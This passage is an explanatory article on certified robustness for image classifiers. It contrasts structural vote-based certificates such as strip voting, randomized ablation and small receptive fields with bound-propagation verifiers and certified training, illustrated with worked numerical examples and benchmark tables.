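# Structural certificates versus bound-propagation certificates for neural networks

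## What a robustness certificate is and how the two kinds differ

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change a neural network's output on a given input. Most certificates are for image classifiers, which take in a picture's pixels and return a score for each possible label. One kind, bound propagation, starts from the range of values an attacker could give each pixel and calculates, layer by layer through the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how far the final scores could move. The other kind, a structural certificate, relies on the classifier's design. If the answer comes from many separate votes, and a sticker on the picture can affect only a few of them, then the sticker cannot overturn a large enough lead, whatever is printed on it.

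Proof is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In their tests, about half of the handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but none were after far fainter changes optimized against the network. Current models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) had full access to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. In 38% of image pairs, the model then named an object the attackers had chosen, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real one was.

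Ordinary defences have a poor record. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) re-tested one that smooths away abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, on the theory that adversarial stickers contain many of them. Against a standard attack with a 42 by 42 pixel patch, the defended classifier kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Against an attack adapted to the smoothing, accuracy fell to 14%. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that across the field, researchers have published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

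### Certificates, threat models and accuracy

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one input image, no change within the threat model alters the classifier's output. The threat model is the exact set of changes that the attacker may make. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) stress in *PatchCURE* that the guarantee holds even against attackers who know the defence and the model in full detail. It also holds against attack methods that nobody has invented yet. The proof does not cover changes outside the threat model, so a certificate against one sticker of a given size does not guarantee protection against two.

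Researchers summarize a defended classifier by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. The definition requires correct classification because a classifier that labeled every image "ship" would be useless, even though no attack could change its output.

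Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 pixel patch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. About a quarter of the test images were therefore classified correctly but without a proof that no patch could change the result. Some of those images may be vulnerable to a real attack, and others may be safe. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack, and the accuracy measured under any attack that researchers run is an upper bound.

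Unlike test images, the images that reach a deployed system come without a correct label or any assurance that nobody has tampered with them. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier defences based on masking parts of the image can never certify a patched copy of a certified image if that copy fools the underlying network. These defences still recover the right label for the copy, but their users cannot confirm this from the copy alone.

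### The smallest gap

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, state verification as an optimization problem. Take the true label and one rival label. Over all inputs x′ that the threat model allows, find the minimum of

(score of the true label on x′) − (score of the rival on x′).

If the minimum is positive for every rival label, the true label always scores highest and the input is certified. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) formulates the problem the same way.

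Suppose that a classifier gives an unaltered photograph of a stop sign a score of 9 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit", the closest rival, so the gap is 4. Suppose also that the worst sticker in the threat model would shrink the gap to 1. The photograph is then safe, but computing that smallest gap exactly is hard (the problem is NP-complete for common networks), so most verifiers use a relaxation. They replace the set of scores that an attacker can reach with a larger, simpler set and find the smallest gap over that. The computed gap can be smaller than the true one but never larger. A computed gap of 0.3 therefore proves the photograph safe, while −0.5 is inconclusive because the scores that produce it may lie in the part of the larger set that no sticker in the threat model can reach.

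A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose classification an attacker can change. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Relaxation keeps a verifier sound but makes it incomplete. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the resulting false alarms and the usual remedy, branch-and-bound. When an alarm turns out to be false, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each of them more tightly. *E-Globe* (2026) tightens both an upper and a lower bound on the smallest gap. An upper bound below zero yields an actual attack, and a lower bound above zero yields a certificate.

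Some certificates also carry a small chance of error. Deterministic verification never passes an attackable input, but probabilistic verification may, because the verifier relies on random sampling. Its designers fix the probability of this error in advance, typically at 0.1%. Sampling is necessary when a method relies on more altered copies of an image than anyone could classify. Levine and Feizi give the example of a classifier that uses 45 randomly chosen pixels of a 784-pixel handwritten digit. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose those pixels, so the verifier can only sample the votes. If the classifier instead uses a band of neighbouring columns, the band has only 28 possible positions in a digit 28 pixels wide, and the verifier can count every vote.

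### Three threat models

An image in the CIFAR-10 format measures 32 by 32 pixels. That makes 1,024 pixels and, with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers.

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one small contiguous region of the image and can set all its pixels to any values. This is the usual model of a physical sticker. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses square patches of 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels, which cover 0.4% and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. The larger square fits into the image in 784 positions. Chiang and colleagues note that a certificate against a square also covers every other shape that fits inside it.

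A sparse attack can set a limited number of pixels, anywhere in the image, to any values. With 25 pixels, the attacker has roughly 10^50 choices of location, compared with 784 for the 5 by 5 patch. Each 5 by 5 patch attack is also a 25-pixel sparse attack, so a certificate against the sparse attack also covers the patch, but a certificate against the patch does not cover every 25-pixel sparse attack.

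A norm-bounded attack may change every pixel, as long as the total change, measured by a norm, stays under a limit. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity limits are 2/255 and 8/255, which are two and eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale used to store colour. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, treating each image's 3,072 colour values as coordinates from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues report results for an l2 limit of 0.25, which allows a change of just over one step to every value at once, or about 64 steps to a single value.

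Certificates against norm-bounded attacks do not cover patch or sparse attacks, or vice versa. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its values by 255 steps, which exceeds all of these norm limits, while a faint change to the whole image falls outside the patch and sparse models. Chiang and colleagues call whole-image changes unrealistic as a model of physical attacks, in which someone alters an object that fills only part of the picture. An attacker who can edit the image file could realistically make such changes.

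### Replacing the weights

One test separates structural certificates from bound propagation: replace the trained weights with arbitrary numbers and check how much of the proof survives.

Suppose an attacker can place one 5 by 5 pixel sticker anywhere on a 32 by 32 pixel photograph of a stop sign. A structural defence might hide all of the photograph except a vertical strip four pixels wide, have a network classify what remains, and repeat this for all 32 positions of the strip (a strip that runs off one edge continues at the other). The defence then outputs the most common label. If the network labels 26 strips "stop" and 6 "speed limit", the output is "stop". The sticker overlaps only eight strips wherever it is placed, so even if it changes all eight labels from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still leads by 18 to 14. This guarantee can be established without examining the inside of the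 network.

If we replace the network's weights with random ones, the votes change, probably leaving no clear leader, and the photograph loses its certificate. But the theorem that a lead of more than sixteen votes withstands any 5 by 5 sticker still holds. Levine and Feizi's theorems about such schemes begin "For any image x, base classifier f" and require only that hidden pixels not affect the output of the base classifier, the network that casts the votes.

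A bound-propagation verifier fixes a position for the same sticker, lets each pixel underneath range from black to white, and holds the other pixels at their true values. Then it works out, layer by layer, the range that each internal number can take (by interval arithmetic, in the simplest version), until it has a lowest possible score for "stop" and a highest possible score for each other label. If the lowest score for "stop" is above the highest score for every other label at all 784 positions, the photograph is certified. Each layer's ranges depend on its weights, as the formulas in Chiang and colleagues show, so the verifier must recompute everything when the weights change.

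The test needs some care, because bound propagation also has a theorem for arbitrary weights, namely that interval arithmetic gives valid ranges for any network. The structural certificate for this photograph also depends on the weights, because they determine the votes. Both kinds of certificate give a lower bound on the same smallest gap, measured in votes for the structural certificate and in scores for bound propagation. They differ in what limits the damage. In the structural case, the attacker's greatest possible effect, eight votes here, follows from the widths of the strip and the sticker, so a designer can calculate it before training. In bound propagation, it depends on the trained weights, and the verifier has to compute it from them separately for each image.

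Voting on strips is only one design that passes, and Xiang and colleagues describe others in *PatchCURE*. Some restrict the receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given internal feature, so that a sticker corrupts only a known number of features. PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies many masked copies of the picture, relies on at least one mask covering the sticker completely. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies, is harder to categorize because its theorem also holds for any classifier, but an attacker who may alter every pixel can influence every vote.

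### Where the division falls

Published taxonomies mostly sort methods by other properties. Li and colleagues divide verification methods first into complete and incomplete, then into deterministic and probabilistic, then by network type, and finally by technique. (They knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic.) *E-Globe* still treats complete versus incomplete as the typical division. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) traces methods to reachability analysis, optimization and search.

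Classifying certificates as structural or bound-propagation groups them differently from classifying them by completeness and determinism. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, strip voting and interval arithmetic belong to the same category because both are deterministic and incomplete. (Strip voting is incomplete because a narrow lead fails the vote test even when no real sticker could change the votes of all eight strips.) Branch-and-bound can use the same kind of propagated bounds as an incomplete verifier, but it belongs to a different category because it is complete.

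The closest precedent, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), surveys only patch defences. It sorts 17 defences by technique into bound propagation, small receptive fields and masking. The last two are structural, and only one of the 17 defences, that of Chiang and colleagues, propagates bounds. For norm-bounded attacks, by contrast, most of the deterministic methods in Li and colleagues' survey compute their bounds from the weights.

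The choice between structural and bound-propagation certificates depends on what each kind assumes about the attacker and the deployed system, how well it scales to large networks and images, and which attacks and properties it can express. The number of methods of each kind matters little.

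## The case for computing bounds through the trained weights

Supporters of bound propagation want a proof about the network that will be deployed. Strip voting gets its guarantee by changing how the classifier works, and its designers choose the strip width for stickers of a certain size. Bound propagation works on an ordinary network that classifies the whole picture once. The verifier does the extra work, and if the threat model changes, it can start from different pixel ranges without changing the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point against randomized smoothing, whose repeated classification adds work to every prediction and makes it unsuitable for some applications.

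Supporters also want stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts never changed the network's label, but an exhaustive search under the same limit on changes to the image found an altered version that the network classified as a two.

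### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) relies on interval arithmetic alone. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, called biases. If the inputs have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, Gowal and colleagues compute the ranges of the outputs as

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. Most layers then apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To pass a range through it, the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends. The whole calculation costs about as much as classifying the image twice.

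Consider an image with only two pixels and an l-infinity limit of 1/255, or one step. Let x₁ and x₂ be the attacker's changes in steps, so that both lie between −1 and 1. The network has two internal values, or neurons, h₁ and h₂, and its output is the gap between the true label and its only rival:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

gap = 3·ReLU(h₁) − 4·ReLU(h₂) + 5.5

The gap is 8.5 on the unaltered image. The worst attack, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, shrinks the gap to 0.5, so the image is safe. A verifier has to prove this without knowing the worst attack.

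Both pixel ranges have centre 0 and half-width 1. By the formulas, h₁ has centre 1 and half-width 2, so it ranges from −1 to 3, and h₂ ranges from −2 to 2. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 3 and 0 to 2. The lowest gap these ranges allow is 3·0 − 4·2 + 5.5 = −2.5, so IBP cannot certify the image.

The error arises because the interval calculation treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. For h₂ to reach 2, the attacker must choose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which makes h₁ equal 1. The interval calculation combines h₂ = 2 with an h₁ of zero or less, which no input produces. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a simpler example without a ReLU. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with the same pixel ranges. Each lies between −2 and 2, so intervals put y₁ + y₂ between −4 and 4. But y₁ + y₂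 equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The computed interval is twice as wide as it should be, and in a deep network such errors compound from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds and the backward pass

CROWN, a verifier from 2018, avoids this error by bounding the output with a linear formula in the pixels. It works backward from the gap. At each layer, it replaces every ReLU with a straight line and writes each neuron in terms of the layer before, until only pixels remain. Terms for the same pixel can then cancel. As Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP*, the method adds no error when every step is linear, so it bounds y₁ + y₂ exactly.

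All of CROWN's error therefore comes from the ReLUs. If a neuron's range [l, u] lies entirely above zero, its ReLU changes nothing, and if the range lies entirely below zero, the ReLU outputs zero. Both cases are exactly linear. A neuron whose range includes both signs is called unstable, and CROWN encloses its ReLU between two lines:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

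CROWN bounds the gap from below by using the lower line for each neuron that increases the gap and the upper line for each neuron that decreases it. It sets the lower line's slope, α, to 1 if the range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise.

In the example, h₁ runs from −1 to 3, so the rule sets α = 1 and the lower line is h₁ itself. The upper line for h₂ is (h₂ + 2)/2. Substituting both gives

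gap ≥ 3h₁ − 2(h₂ + 2) + 5.5 = x₁ + 5x₂ + 4.5.

This formula reaches its minimum of −1.5 when both pixels are −1. That bound is one unit tighter than the interval bound but still inconclusive.

The rule for α is only a guess. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead treat the slopes as adjustable numbers and search for those that give the highest lower bound, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the verifier unsound. Here the best slope is 2/3. The formula becomes

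gap ≥ 2h₁ − 2h₂ + 1.5 = 4x₂ + 3.5,

in which x₁ has cancelled, and the bound rises to −0.5. In deeper networks, better slopes also narrow the ranges of later neurons, which tightens the lines for those neurons too. According to LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, alpha-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the past two rounds of VNN-COMP, the field's annual verification competition.

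### Branch and bound with split constraints

No slope can certify the image, because the remaining error comes from the upper line for h₂. Branch and bound removes it by considering two cases. If h₂ is negative, its ReLU is zero and the gap is at least 5.5. Otherwise the ReLU equals h₂, and with α = 1 for the other neuron,

gap ≥ 3h₁ − 4h₂ + 5.5 = −x₁ + 7x₂ + 8.5 ≥ 0.5.

Both cases are positive, so the image is certified, and 0.5 is the exact worst gap.

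| Method | Lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −2.5 |
| CROWN | −1.5 |
| alpha-CROWN | −0.5 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 (exact) |

This was a lucky choice of neuron. Suppose the verifier splits on h₁ first and then on h₂, and take the case where h₁ is negative and h₂ is not. The gap is now exactly 5.5 − 4x₁ + 4x₂, with no ReLU left to relax or split. Its minimum over all allowed pixel changes is −2.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. At that point h₁ equals 1, so the point does not belong to this case, but plain CROWN cannot exclude it and its bound stays at −2.5.

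Older verifiers handled such constraints with a linear programming solver, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put them into the backward pass. In this case h₁ is negative, so adding β·h₁, for any β of zero or more, can only lower the formula. A lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on the gap. With β = 4,

gap ≥ 5.5 − 4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 9.5 + 8x₂ ≥ 1.5,

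and the case is settled. The penalty has made the excluded point unattractive. Beta-CROWN searches for good values of β in the same way as for the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these penalties is both sound and complete. With plain CROWN it is not complete, because plain CROWN cannot recognize combinations of signs that no input produces.

The gains on real networks are large. On one CIFAR-10 network from a standard benchmark, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,751 seconds per property and ran out of time on 39% of them. Beta-CROWN averaged 5.7 seconds and finished them all. Wang and colleagues also tested networks trained on adversarial images but not trained for certification. On one classifier of handwritten digits, plain CROWN certified 1% of 200 test images and beta-CROWN certified 70.5%. Attacks showed that no verifier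 could exceed 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 2/255, CROWN certified 21.5% and beta-CROWN 46.5%, with an upper limit of 65%. These results are the best support for the claim that a verifier can work on a network that wasn't trained for certification, although almost a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images remained undecided.

### Training a network to be easy to bound

The claim fails for networks that reach higher accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training, which trains a network on images as an attack alters them, on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The network reached 88.7% accuracy on clean images and 72.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for perturbations of up to 2/255. Their verifier, which combines alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN, could not certify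 any of the first ten test images within a 1,000-second limit.

Certified training addresses this by training the network on the bound as well. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the true label scores too low. Gowal and colleagues add a second loss, computed from the worst scores the intervals allow, which are the lower limit for the true label and the upper limit for every other label. With two labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−gap)). In the two-pixel example, it is about 0.0002 for the unaltered image, where the gap is 8.5, and 2.58 for the interval bound of −2.5. For this image, certified training would therefore change the weights much more than ordinary training, which would hardly change them.

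One possible change is to halve the weight of 4 on the neuron h₂. This raises the interval bound from −2.5 to 1.5, so even the verifier that uses the least compute certifies the image. The gap on the unaltered image stays at 8.5, because h₂ is zero there. But the change also reduces h₂'s effect on every other image, including those where it helps to tell the labels apart.

Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt in this way on a large scale, so intervals that are very loose for an arbitrary network become tight for one trained with them. Training is unstable if the attack limit and the weight of the worst-case loss are too high at the start, so they begin with both at zero and gradually raise the limit to its full size and the weight to one half. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%.

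Certified training also weakens the original argument, because developers must choose a threat model before training and fit the weights to it, much as the designer of a structural defence chooses a strip to suit the expected sticker. The verifier still proves a property of the network that will be deployed, and that network still has an ordinary architecture.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

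The main objection to certified training is that it lowers clean accuracy. In experiments, tighter bounds have given worse results than loose ones, even though loose bounds seem an obvious cause of the problem because they penalize the network for attacks that do not exist. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bound and certified each network with the kind used to train it. With intervals, 86.8% of test images were certifiably robust, compared with 70.2% for the tighter CROWN bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals reached 29.0%, and none of the tighter methods that fitted into memory exceeded 24.3%.

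Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for the looser one. Yet hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than intervals, certified 83.7% of the digits, three percentage points fewer than intervals did. The problem must therefore be finding good weights, not the tighter bounds themselves. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and this works poorly when the loss is jagged.

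One source of trouble is discontinuity. CROWN's rule for choosing the slope switches abruptly between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, suppose that training lowers the bias of h₁ from 1 toward 0. Just above 0, the rule still sets the slope to 1, and CROWN's bound on the gap is close to −4.5. At 0, the rule changes the slope to 0, and the bound jumps to −2.5. The network itself has barely changed. Gradient descent sees only the local slope of the loss, so it gets no warning of the jump and can end up in a region with worse solutions. (Just above 0, CROWN's bound is also worse than the interval bound of −2.5. It is usually tighter than intervals, but not always.)

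The other source is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights along a line and measure the degree of the polynomial, or ratio of polynomials, needed to describe the bound. The degree is 1 for intervals, so the bound consists of straight pieces. With CROWN, the degree can grow exponentially with depth, and by their formula it could reach 18 million for a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

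Two of the relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues tested help to separate the effects of discontinuity and sensitivity. hBox's bounds are discontinuous but have low sensitivity, while DeepZ's are continuous but highly sensitive. Training with either one produced worse networks than training with intervals. Other causes are still possible, since the relaxations differ in more than these two properties. The researchers also tried to repair the relaxations, but fixing one property often made another worse, and no repaired version beat intervals.

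*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly. It kept the relaxations unchanged and smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. If jaggedness is the problem, tighter bounds should then do better, and on a small network they did. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 37.7% with intervals and 36.7% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. Smoothing lowered the interval result to 34.1% and raised the DeepPoly result to 39.0%. With smoothing, DeepPoly also beat intervals at 8/255, but its 22.2% was still below the 25.7% that intervals reached without smoothing.

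A version of smoothing that needs less computation worked on somewhat larger networks. At 2/255, it raised certified accuracy on one of them to 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for a strong rival method on the same architecture, and clean accuracy was two points higher. The remaining obstacle is that the tight bounds took too much computation for Balauca and colleagues to use them on the seven-layer network that the best methods use.

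### Mixing attacks with bounds

The methods that hold the current records still use loose intervals, but rely on them less by combining them with attacks. An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss, because a worse attack may exist, while intervals overestimate it. These methods use a loss between the two estimates. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, while CC-IBP averages the score gaps before computing the loss. SABR computes intervals over a small box around the attacked image instead of the full set of allowed changes.

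These losses are no longer guaranteed bounds, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network over the full threat model, usually by branch and bound. Training with intervals makes the network easy enough to bound, and the more powerful verifier can certify inputs that intervals alone cannot.

Intervals can make up a small share of the loss. Melis and colleagues varied the share from 0.05% to 5% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As the share fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

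The newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the certified network, or student, is trained to match. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities and uses the intervals only in a separate loss term. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for l-infinity attacks.

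| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CC-IBP | 79.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 26.5 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| Adversarial training (AD-CERT's teachers) | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |

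The rows for CC-IBP and CC-Dist come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and are averages over six training runs. The other rows come from Melis and colleagues, and each zero they report for a teacher is based on only ten images.

Small differences in this table mean little. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained the leading methods under equal conditions, found that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably once the older ones are tuned equally carefully. The set-up also affects the comparison between the two teacher methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist. At 2/255, AD-CERT was 5.4 points of certified accuracy ahead when Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist, but it leads the published CC-Dist figures by less than one point. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the difference.

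At 2/255, training with intervals alone gives clean accuracy 21 points below that of AD-CERT's teacher. AD-CERT narrows the gap to 9.5 points and certifies more images. On TinyImageNet, the gap falls from 20 points to less than 7. Mixing attacks with bounds therefore weakens the objection considerably when the attack limit is small. However, these figures understate the full loss of clean accuracy, because adversarial training also lowers the teacher's accuracy, which is 15 points lower at 8/255 than at 2/255.

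The objection still stands at 8/255. AD-CERT has almost 20 points less clean accuracy than its teacher and certifies 35.8% of the images, less than four points more than Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018. A better verifier could add less than one point, because the network classifies only 36.7% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits in this setting. SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, certifies 40.4% of the images at 8/255 and has 54.8% clean accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's results.

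## The case for guarantees from votes and receptive fields

The designer of a structural certificate only counts the votes or features within an attacker's reach and assumes that the attacker controls them completely. The network therefore does not need weights that a verifier can bound tightly, a requirement that lowers accuracy in certified training. The count is the same for a small network and for one with billions of weights. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) stresses the practical consequence that a defence that accepts any image classifier can benefit from every advance in image classification.

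### Votes from scattered pixels

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) applies this idea to sparse attacks. A base classifier labels many ablations of the picture, which are copies that show only k randomly chosen pixels. The defence outputs the label with the most votes.

Suppose that the picture has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them. An ablation that shows none of the changed pixels is identical to the same ablation of the original picture, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Only ablations that show at least one changed pixel can produce a different vote. Their share of all possible ablations is

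Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. No label's share of the votes can therefore rise or fall by more than Δ, and a label with more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes keeps its majority. The proof requires nothing of the base classifier except that it returns the same label for the same input.

If each ablation shows 45 of a digit's 784 pixels, changing eight pixels gives Δ = 0.378, so the leading label needs more than 87.8% of the votes. Levine and Feizi estimate the vote shares by sampling 1,000 ablations to find the leading label and 10,000 more to set a lower bound on its share, with a 5% chance of error.

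Levine and Feizi store a pixel of brightness v as two numbers, v and 1 − v, and a hidden pixel as two zeros. Two zeros match no shade of grey, so the base classifier cannot confuse hidden pixels with black ones, as it could if the defence set them to black. A rival method from the same year filled the hidden pixels with random values, so the network had no direct information about which pixels were real. Its median certificate for a digit covered changes to four pixels, compared with eight for randomized ablation.

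### Strips and blocks

Randomized ablation could also certify a picture against a 5 by 5 patch by treating the patch as a sparse attack on 25 pixels. But such certificates are hard to obtain, because at least one of the scattered pixels shown is likely to lie in the patch. In their later paper on patch attacks, Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8 by 8 pixel picture and a 3 by 3 patch. If an ablation shows four scattered pixels, the chance that at least one lies in the patch is 0.463. If it shows a 2 by 2 block, the chance is 0.25, because only 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch. By the majority rule above, the leading label needs more than 96.3% of the votes with scattered pixels and more than 75% with blocks.

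The difference is larger for a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image. A vertical strip four pixels wide keeps 128 pixels, and the patch overlaps a quarter of all such strips. An ablation that keeps 128 scattered pixels would include part of the patch about 97% of the time, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough for a certificate.

A patch p pixels wide affects p + w − 1 strips of width w, because a strip overlaps a patch starting at column i only if the strip starts somewhere from column i − w + 1 to column i + p − 1. In this example, the patch affects eight strips, and each of their votes can switch from the leading label to a rival. For square blocks, the argument applies both horizontally and vertically, so the patch affects (p + w − 1)² votes.

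Levine and Feizi give each label a number and resolve ties in favour of the lower one. Their theorem for strips guarantees that the output remains label c if, for every other label c′,

n(c) ≥ n(c′) + 2(p + w − 1) + t,

where n counts a label's votes, and t is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, "stop" needs a lead of 16 votes, or 17 if "speed limit" would win a tie. The table applies this rule to four possible vote counts.

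| "Stop" | "Speed limit" | Abstentions | Lead | Worst result after an attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 0 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 to 16 | Only if "stop" wins ties |
| 23 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 15 to 17 | No |
| 18 | 1 | 13 | 17 | 10 to 9 | Yes |

The last row would fail the majority rule for random samples, since "stop" has only 56% of the votes and would need more than 75%. Strip voting needs no sampling, so it can compare the two labels directly, and this makes it worth letting the base classifier abstain. In a picture of a handwritten digit, many strips show only black background, and forcing a guess on these would add votes to an arbitrary label. Levine and Feizi found that abstaining helped substantially on digits but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

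Vertical strips work well against a square patch but badly against a wide one. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has almost the same area as the 5 by 5 square, but it overlaps 27 of the 32 strips. A certificate would need a lead of 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 votes. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that such patches reduced the certified accuracy of strip voting almost to zero. They argue that attackers have no reason to prefer squares, and do not accept strip voting as a general patch defence. Blocks are less sensitive to the patch's shape, but they require classifying 1,024 ablations instead of 32.

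The theorem is also stricter than it needs to be. In the table's third row, it assumes that all eight strips the sticker can affect had voted "stop". But the nine votes for "speed limit" might come from strips spread across the picture, with at least two in every run of eight neighbouring strips. The sticker could then change at most six votes from "stop" to "speed limit", wherever the attacker placed it, and "stop" would still win by 17 to 15.

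Metzen and Yatsura turn this observation into a tighter rule. For each position of the patch, they require the true label's lead among the votes the patch can't reach to exceed the number of votes it can reach. On the same trained networks, this rule typically certified about three percentage points more of the images than Levine and Feizi's. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), all existing voting certificates for a single label compare votes in one of these two ways.

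### Small receptive fields

Strip voting runs the base classifier once for every strip. A convolutional network can produce local votes in a single run if its receptive field is small. Convolutional networks calculate each internal value from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 values. The region of the image that each value depends on grows with each layer, so after two such layers it is 5 by 5 pixels. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, each feature in the last layer depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the pictures it usually classifies.

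BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 in which many of the windows are only one value wide. In one version, each final feature depends on a region of 17 by 17 pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields a grid of 26 by 26 features, each with a score for every label. This is similar to classifying many small crops of the picture separately, but neighbouring crops share most of the calculation. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that this BagNet took 12 milliseconds per picture, about the same as ResNet-50, while strip voting took 388 milliseconds.

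*PatchGuard* also gives the formula for how many features a patch can reach. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields start s pixels apart, the patch reaches at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

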